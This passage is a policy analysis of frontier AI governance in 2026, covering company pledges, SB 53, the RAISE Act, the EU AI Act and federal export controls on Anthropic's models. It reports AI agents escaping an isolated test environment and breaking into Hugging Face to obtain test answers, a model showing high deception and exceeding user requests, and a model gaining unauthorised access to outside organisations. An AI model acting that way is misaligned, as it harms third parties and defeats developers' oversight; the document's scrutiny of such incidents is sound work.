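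No deadline had arrived by early December, so it was too early to judge compliance. The dates are still an improvement on the White House commitments, because compliance can be judged by whether a company has an auditor on January 1. But the companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and they set no date for an auditor to finish an audit. The findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and the announced terms do not require anyone to publish them, so a company could meet every deadline without the public learning whether its controls worked.

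### Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's shelved model

Anthropic once made a stronger promise than any in the accord. In September 2023, it committed in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what competitors did. It dropped this promise in the third version of the policy, in February 2026.

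Anthropic said it made the change because tests of dangerous capabilities had proved less conclusive than it had hoped, Washington had become hostile to regulation, and the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve alone. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. It keeps a promise to delay development, but only if Anthropic believes that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

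Kaplan makes a serious argument that the world may end up no safer if a careful company stops and careless ones don't. But competition was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause only if competitors also showed restraint would have been a different promise. Anthropic changed its policy openly, and nothing public shows that it had reached the point where the old text would have required a pause, so it seems wrong to call this a breach. The change does show how little such a promise can be relied on, since the company could rewrite it as the drawbacks of keeping it became clear.

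The change is also in tension with the promise Anthropic signed in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. The Seoul text lets each company set its own thresholds, so a company could argue that a revised framework still complies. Duball reports that by September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the industry's most vocal advocate of pacing development. This fits the company's reasoning. If the problem with pausing is that competitors carry on, the remedy is an obligation that binds all of them, which neither a unilateral pledge nor a deal with one company can provide.

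On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception, and it tended to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* describes the decision as a delay and traces it to concerns that the company's researchers had raised.

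This is better evidence of restraint than anything in the 2023 scores. OpenAI had promoted the model as state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity and other fields, and holding it back presumably cost money and gave competitors time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, described how new safeguards were determining how fast the company worked. The company had also recently paused development of other models over similar worries.

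But OpenAI was under heavy outside pressure. The Hugging Face break-in had led to a class action against the company, and it announced its decision the day before the White House meeting. It is also unclear whether any written promise required OpenAI to hold the model back. Jain referred to a bar that OpenAI sets for itself and can change. If the company had quietly lowered that bar and released the model, outsiders might never have known there had been a choice. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it.

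Anthropic gave up a written promise before the promise had visibly applied, and OpenAI showed restraint that perhaps no promise required. Neither case clearly tests whether companies keep their word. Together they suggest that a company's published commitments are a poor guide to what it will do in a hard case, since it may do less or more than it promised.

### Lessons from pollution pledges

Chemical companies made similar promises decades earlier, and researchers have had time to measure the results. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes. The association required its members to join. In its early years the programme had no outside verification, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

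*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that their plants had to report to the federal government. It found that companies that joined Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary programme, were dirtier than others in their lines of business and then improved more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covered a longer period and used a method designed to account for members choosing to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants. The likely explanation is that membership protects a company's reputation whether or not the company keeps its commitments.

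The 33/50 programme had a much better design. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies took part, and the country reached the 50% target a year early.

It is hard to tell how much of the decline in releases was due to the 33/50 programme. The baseline was 1988, so cuts that companies had made before the programme existed counted towards its goals. Cuts by companies that never joined also counted. In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) found that joining reduced releases in the chemical industry between 1991 and 1993, even after they allowed for the kinds of company that joined. But two of the programme's 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and companies were already phasing them out because the law required it. When Gamper-Rabindran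 (2006) excluded those two in *Did the EPA's Voluntary Industrial Toxics Program Reduce Emissions?*, much of the apparent benefit disappeared. Vidovic and Khanna (2007) attributed the decline mainly to a trend that was under way before the programme began.

The evidence that 33/50 worked is therefore contested, while the evidence on early Responsible Care is fairly consistently bad. Their different designs may explain this, since companies in 33/50 had numerical targets, deadlines and a government agency tracking their progress. Khanna and Damon also found that companies joined 33/50 partly for public recognition and partly to reduce their future costs under mandatory rules, so some of the incentive to join came from the law. Sanctions also seem to affect who joins. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes and found that heavier polluters tended to join where there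 was no credible threat of expulsion.

By these standards, the White House commitments of 2023 resemble early Responsible Care, with general principles and nobody checking compliance. The accord of September 2026 is somewhat closer to 33/50 because it has dates and auditors, but it lacks numerical targets and a public count of results. Researchers could judge both chemical programmes only because a uniform rule, a federal law of 1986, made plants report their toxic releases every year, whether or not they had joined a voluntary programme. AI developers have no equivalent register of how their models and safeguards perform, and better drafting of a pledge can't make up for that. The safety frameworks that some statutes now require are a first step towards such a register.

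## What do the frontier AI laws require, and how have they been enforced?

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act require the largest frontier developers to assess severe risks from their models, explain how they manage those risks, and report serious incidents. Only the EU's law directly requires companies to test their models and reduce the risks they find. Enforcement has barely started. By early December 2026, the EU had sent companies questions but announced no fines for breaching these duties, and New York's law was not yet in force. California had sued OpenAI over a break-in by its AI agents, but mainly under older laws on business conduct and public nuisance.

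### The three laws compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act, models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it, review it yearly | Publish it and follow it | Not in the Act, but the code of practice requires one |
| Testing | No set tests, but a summary of risk assessments with each new model | Close to California's | Evaluation, including simulated attacks |
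| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff and an anonymous internal channel | No section on them | Confidential channel to the AI Office |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, plus a new state office for registration | European Commission, through its AI Office |
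| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforceable from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2026 |

The EU allows much larger penalties than California. For a developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the EU's ceiling would be $600 million. California's Attorney General would have to prove 600 separate violations of SB 53 to reach the same sum.

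### California turns promises into duties

Unlike the pledges of 2023 and 2024, SB 53 has an enforcer, but companies write most of the rules they can be held to. A company's safety framework must cover ten subjects, listed in AGORA's copy of the law. They include the thresholds for deciding that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company then applies, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the use of outside evaluators. The framework must also address models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

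A catastrophic risk here is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

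The state can sue a large developer for failing to publish a framework or for breaking its own, but it does not approve frameworks or set the thresholds in them. This gives developers an incentive to write vague frameworks, which are harder to break than precise ones.

An early dispute under the law involved this kind of vagueness. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting against instructions. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring them only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. OpenAI had written the disputed sentence and could rewrite it. No penalty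 over the release is publicly known.

A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need permission to make the change. If a developer had put a promise like Anthropic's old pause commitment into its SB 53 framework, it could still withdraw the promise, but it would have to explain why publicly.

SB 53 also bans some false statements. A developer may not mislead people about catastrophic risks from its models or how it manages them, and a large developer may not mislead them about whether it follows its framework. (Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.)

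When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Companies do not have to run any particular test, and one that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. A large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its risk assessments for models in internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

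Because so much of the information comes from the companies, the state relies mainly on whistleblower rules to learn what they leave out. A developer may not silence or punish employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

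These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who finds the same evidence has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. This coverage seems too narrow, since people outside the safety team may be the first to see that a company is ignoring that team.

In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) encouraged California to treat a developer as compliant with the state's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. A bespoke deal could then have replaced a uniform rule. The final law allows substitution only for incident reporting, where the emergency office may accept federal laws, regulations or guidance that are about as strict as California's rules or stricter.

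A contract between a federal body and a frontier developer overrides SB 53, but only where its terms strictly conflict with the law. CAISI's testing agreements probably don't override it, because they reportedly lack legal force and nothing in their announced terms conflicts with a duty to publish a framework. A defence contract with strict secrecy clauses might override it.

### New York adds a register and a faster deadline

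Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. It brought New York's law closer to California's, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out several differences, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

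California requires a framework that describes how a developer "approaches" each subject, while New York requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" it (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026). A court could use New York's wording against a company whose framework makes no specific commitments, but no court has yet interpreted it.

New York also has a register. From 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the previous five years. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner after a material change, and large developers share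 the cost of running the scheme.

The state will publish the list of companies that have filed. California's SB 53 has no such list, so outsiders have to infer whether a company is covered from its computing power and revenue. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is negligible for a company of this size, but the ban on operating without a statement is a more serious threat.

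The new office in the Department of Financial Services can also make rules, which could matter more than any of the differences in the text. New York can add some detail by regulation, whereas California's legislature has to pass another law to tighten the frameworks.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (Public.Law) sets higher penalties after a first violation. As in California, the public cannot use freedom of information law to see incident reports. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* (Public.Law) includes an annual reporting duty that does not start until January 2028.

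### The EU's duties and its negotiated code

The AI Act places its strictest model duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. A provider must evaluate its model using up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and keep the model and its hardware secure. These duties go further than California's. A developer that candidly described a dangerous model and weak safeguards might satisfy SB 53 but would not comply with the AI Act.

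The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and obtain access to do so, order corrective measures, and fine providers (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). No American government body has a comparable published set of powers over frontier models.

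The code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies more detailed guidance on vague requirements like "reduce systemic risks." Independent experts drafted it over most of a year, with comments from about a thousand participants at companies, universities and campaign groups, and published it on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk.

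A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework and give it to the AI Office, send the office a report on each new model, and in many cases bring in independent evaluators. It also agrees to deadlines for first reporting an incident, which range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health.

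Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was among the first signers.

Signing the code is legally voluntary, and the Act applies to Meta even though it refused. But a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements, and the Commission suggests that it compare its own measures with those in the code. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory gets the "increased trust" that the Commission promised, and the Commission can take its commitments into account when setting a fine.

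Companies helped shape the code, but it is uniform rather than bespoke, because a developer that took no part in the talks can sign on the same terms as Google. Regulatory capture is still possible, because large companies had more staff to send to the meetings. The code is also a little less uniform than it looks, because a company can choose which chapters to sign, as xAI did.

The Act also leaves room for bespoke deals with individual companies. If the Commission is seriously concerned about a model's systemic risks, it can open talks with the provider and make any safeguards the provider offers legally binding. The Commission does not appear to have used this power yet.

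### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a testing environment meant to be isolated from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets, but the company found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

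OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It announced the incident on July 21. In an August 26 report, it acknowledged that the agents had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. It said it was isolating its tests more strictly, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. METR investigated separately.

The incident looks like the sort of event that the new laws should bring to a government's attention, but it is doubtful whether any of them required OpenAI to report it.

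SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but this break-in apparently caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The clause most likely to apply covers models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour, though a hacking test presumably isn't one. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could contest. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one anyway.

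The EU's code has a better definition for this case, since its five-day deadline covers cyberattacks involving a signatory's model. But the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and these models were experimental. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a corporate blog post", as 高 reports.

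If OpenAI had no duty to report, the definitions have a serious gap. California's lawmakers probably wanted, reasonably, to spare companies from reporting every minor fault. But an incident in which hundreds of agents escape and attack another company is a warning of worse to come even if no one is hurt, and that warning is most useful before anyone has died and a report becomes compulsory.

### California's suit against OpenAI

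A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

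On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and its business arm, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which protects rights shared by a whole community. The page does not cite SB 53 or the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the state in 2025.

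Bonta chiefly alleges that the attack was foreseeable. He says OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, deliberately removed or left out safeguards during experiments, and then tested the models in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight. In the weeks before the attack, he alleges, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources. Meanwhile, it had assured the public that it strictly controlled such tests.

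The complaint also concerns what OpenAI told investigators. The company acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. Bonta accuses it of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. The state says its subpoenas produced public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

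OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The numbers are the strongest evidence in the complaint because they come from OpenAI's own admissions. They are hard to interpret, since "lost control" could cover anything from a serious attack to an agent briefly visiting the wrong website. But even if most of the undisclosed incidents were trivial, the public learned of them through an official's subpoena. OpenAI's voluntary reports had not revealed them and, as far as outsiders can tell, neither had any reports required by SB 53. Other allegations, such as the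 claim that the company put growth before safety, are interpretations that OpenAI can challenge with its own documents.

Pusateri's complaint about being singled out also has some merit, because officials can choose whom to sue even when a law applies to everyone. But OpenAI's incident was the most conspicuous, so the decision to sue it is weak evidence of favouritism towards its competitors.

The older laws probably suit the case better than SB 53. SB 53 provides for financial penalties, but Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's conduct, which the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law allow. He is also seeking restitution and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation, for each defendant, but a court can sometimes find very many violations when a company has misled the public. Under the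 older laws, the state also doesn't have to show a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage to prove that a statement about safety was misleading.

SB 53 could still become part of the case. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so a plaintiff can use it to sue over violations of other statutes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those include the framework it published under SB 53, the same facts could support a claim under both laws.

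A class action over the break-in is also under way, but only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. Private plaintiffs can cite the law to show what a careful developer should do, but they have to win on some other legal ground. Employees who suffer retaliation are the exception, because they can sue under SB 53 itself.

In December 2026, the state's case was less than three weeks old, and no court had ruled on any of the allegations. Cases like this often settle. A settlement would probably take the form of a consent decree, which would mean California had used uniform laws to obtain a bespoke deal.

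### The AI Office starts with questions

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, says the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright, but dates them to September 1.

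The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to a Euronews story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

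The Commission can fine a company that gives an incomplete or misleading answer to these requests. But legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, probably because it exempts testing before release. If OpenAI or Anthropic refuses to answer on that ground, the EU's courts may have to decide how much of a lab's internal work the Act covers.

The Commission's warnings have been tougher than its actions. On September 11, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recalling a leading American model would be a major legal and diplomatic step. The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and a team that size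 would struggle to investigate more than a few companies closely.

The EU has also opened channels for getting information its staff lack. Members of the public can report suspected violations, companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and insiders can use a confidential whistleblower tool. The tool is open to people who work with an AI provider, so employees whom California's definition excludes may be able to use it.

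### Frameworks, incident counts and federal pre-emption

Nobody has shown that the published frameworks changed what companies do. Many large developers had frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the law may mostly have made existing documents harder to abandon quietly. When the Hugging Face break-in happened, SB 53 already required OpenAI's framework to cover the internal use of models that might evade oversight. The break-in is some evidence that a published framework isn't enough to prevent a serious failure, but it can't show how many other failures the frameworks prevented. A good study would compare companies' safety practices before and after the law, using internal records that the law doesn't make public.

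The number of incident reports is also unknown. California's emergency office must publish anonymous, combined information about them each year, starting in January 2027. A low number could mean that serious incidents are rare, that companies are failing to report them, or that the definition leaves most of them out. Readers will at least be able to compare the number with the 80 incidents that OpenAI acknowledged.

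Congress could pre-empt the California and New York laws, either by overriding them with a federal rule or by forbidding states to regulate the subject. SB 53 explicitly gives way if that happens. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. In *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), the California Attorney General announced that 36 attorneys general from both parties opposed the attempt, and Congress left the provision out.

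President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law. No court is known to have struck down SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and by early December 2026 Congress had still not passed a general pre-emption law.

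In July 2026, *The State AI Law War* (Tokmakov, 2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as lobbying hard for opposite kinds of state law, and concluded that companies should treat the patchwork of state rules as permanent. That conclusion may be too confident, since Congress could still act after another serious incident. The effect of a federal law would depend heavily on its wording. For example, a law that overrode only state rules written for AI could end SB 53 and the RAISE Act while leaving California free to sue OpenAI for misleading the public.

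## What happened when Washington negotiated model releases one at a time?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models three days after their release, and the administration then asked OpenAI to hold back the wide release of its own models. Private talks resolved each case within three weeks. In August the White House finished a general framework for reviewing such models but did not publish it. The administration says companies take part in these reviews voluntarily, while critics call the arrangement licensing in practice. The critics are mostly right about June and July, although the government's power was more like the power to recall a product than the power to license one.

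### From a reporting duty to an invitation

The federal government once had something close to a uniform rule for frontier developers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold California later adopted, had to report on the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its red-team tests. It did not need permission to release the model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly but never finalised that regulation.

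President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. Congress had never voted for it, so a new president could end it without Congress. This is a weakness of uniform rules made by executive order, but it is not good evidence of how long statutes last.

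By the spring of 2026, growing worry about AI-assisted hacking had brought the administration back to the subject. In May, it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign a new order. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that a few last-minute phone calls stopped that draft. It would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The version Trump signed on June 2 allowed up to 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Companies had therefore influenced the terms before any of them had a model under review.

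### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of how capable a model is at cyber operations and to design a voluntary framework around it. The head of the National Security Agency decides whether a model crosses the threshold for a covered frontier model, after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director. Because the benchmark covers only cyber operations, a model that was unusually helpful to someone building a biological weapon could fall outside the order.

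Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The stated purpose of early access is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

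Just Security noted that the order's 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, not before public release, and that those partners may then have privileged access for an indefinite period. A model could therefore stay off the general market for months without anyone exceeding the order's time limit.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. This clause applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. One of these was the Commerce Department's power over exports, which the department used ten days later. A company could not have enforced the first clause in court anyway, because the order creates no rights against the government.

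According to Breaking Defense (2026), companies cannot opt out of the NSA's part in the system. That claim goes further than the text, which directs agencies to build a benchmark but places no duty on developers. The NSA could presumably test any model already on sale, but it would need the company's help to test an unreleased one.

The government has a decent reason to classify the benchmark, because an adversary who knew the tests could work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. But Tech Policy Press points out that even a model's developers may not learn how it scored if they lack security clearance, so the people best placed to fix a dangerous capability might not know the government had found one.

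The Congressional Research Service identified other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new funding.

### Anthropic's Fable 5 comes off the market

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was for general use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), testers including the US government and UK AISI had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

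Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred the company from giving access to either model to foreign nationals anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

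Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not accept the Pentagon's contract terms, and the Pentagon later declared it a supply chain risk. Some observers saw the directive as further punishment, Kahn (2026) reported the next morning in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release broadly.

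### Two accounts of the same Friday

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the flaw was and about how the company responded to it.

A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official said the government had told the company that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the June order, and that the company then dismissed the government's concerns. The official also said Anthropic had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it had refused. He said the flaw made a cyber weapon operable.

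A source close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this to Fox Business. The source said that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. According to the source, officials asked the company in the first call to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes but gave no details of the problem.

Outsiders cannot establish who said what on the phone, but there is more evidence about the flaw itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable finding, and that at least eight other models, three of them from other companies, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, the shutdown removed very little danger, because an attacker could have used one of the other models.

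Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of the protections whose supposed weakness had justified the directive. But Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's opinion, and it had a strong incentive to minimise the flaw.

The government has published no technical evidence to support its position. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cited anonymous sources who suggested that officials feared a group linked to China might use the flaw to reach Mythos. Solid intelligence about this could explain the hurry, but nobody has confirmed it. The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of how severe the flaw was. It is still unclear whether Anthropic responded badly to a reasonable request.

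### The talks and the price of return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and the two sides held daily virtual meetings. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials. The officials said they would lift the restrictions once Anthropic had dealt with the government's security concerns, according to people who described the talks to Bloomberg, in a story carried by Fortune (2026).

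On June 26, Lutnick granted the first relief by letting a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. The permission also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The exemption for Anthropic's staff was overdue. Rozenshtein had warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such controls might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

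On June 30, Lutnick wrote to Brown that the two models no longer needed export licences, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

Lutnick said that Anthropic had promised in exchange to watch for security problems and deal with them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell officials about malicious use, as The Next Web reported. These terms are vague, and Anthropic could reasonably have said that it was already meeting much of the first one. The company's own list is more specific:

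- For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give the government expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the evaluators.
- It will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
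- It will work towards a shared voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic described this list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much the government gained. The company gave no dates and no amount of computing power, and nobody has announced a penalty for falling short. But these promises differ from the voluntary commitments of 2023 because Commerce could send another letter, and a company that has lost its main product overnight has good reason to avoid a second dispute.

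The most definite change was that Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more of legitimate users' harmless requests during ordinary programming. This tradeoff may be worthwhile, but if other models can produce the same results, the security gain is small.

### Did the government have the power to do this?

The directive took the form of an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce had often used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. They take effect at once, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

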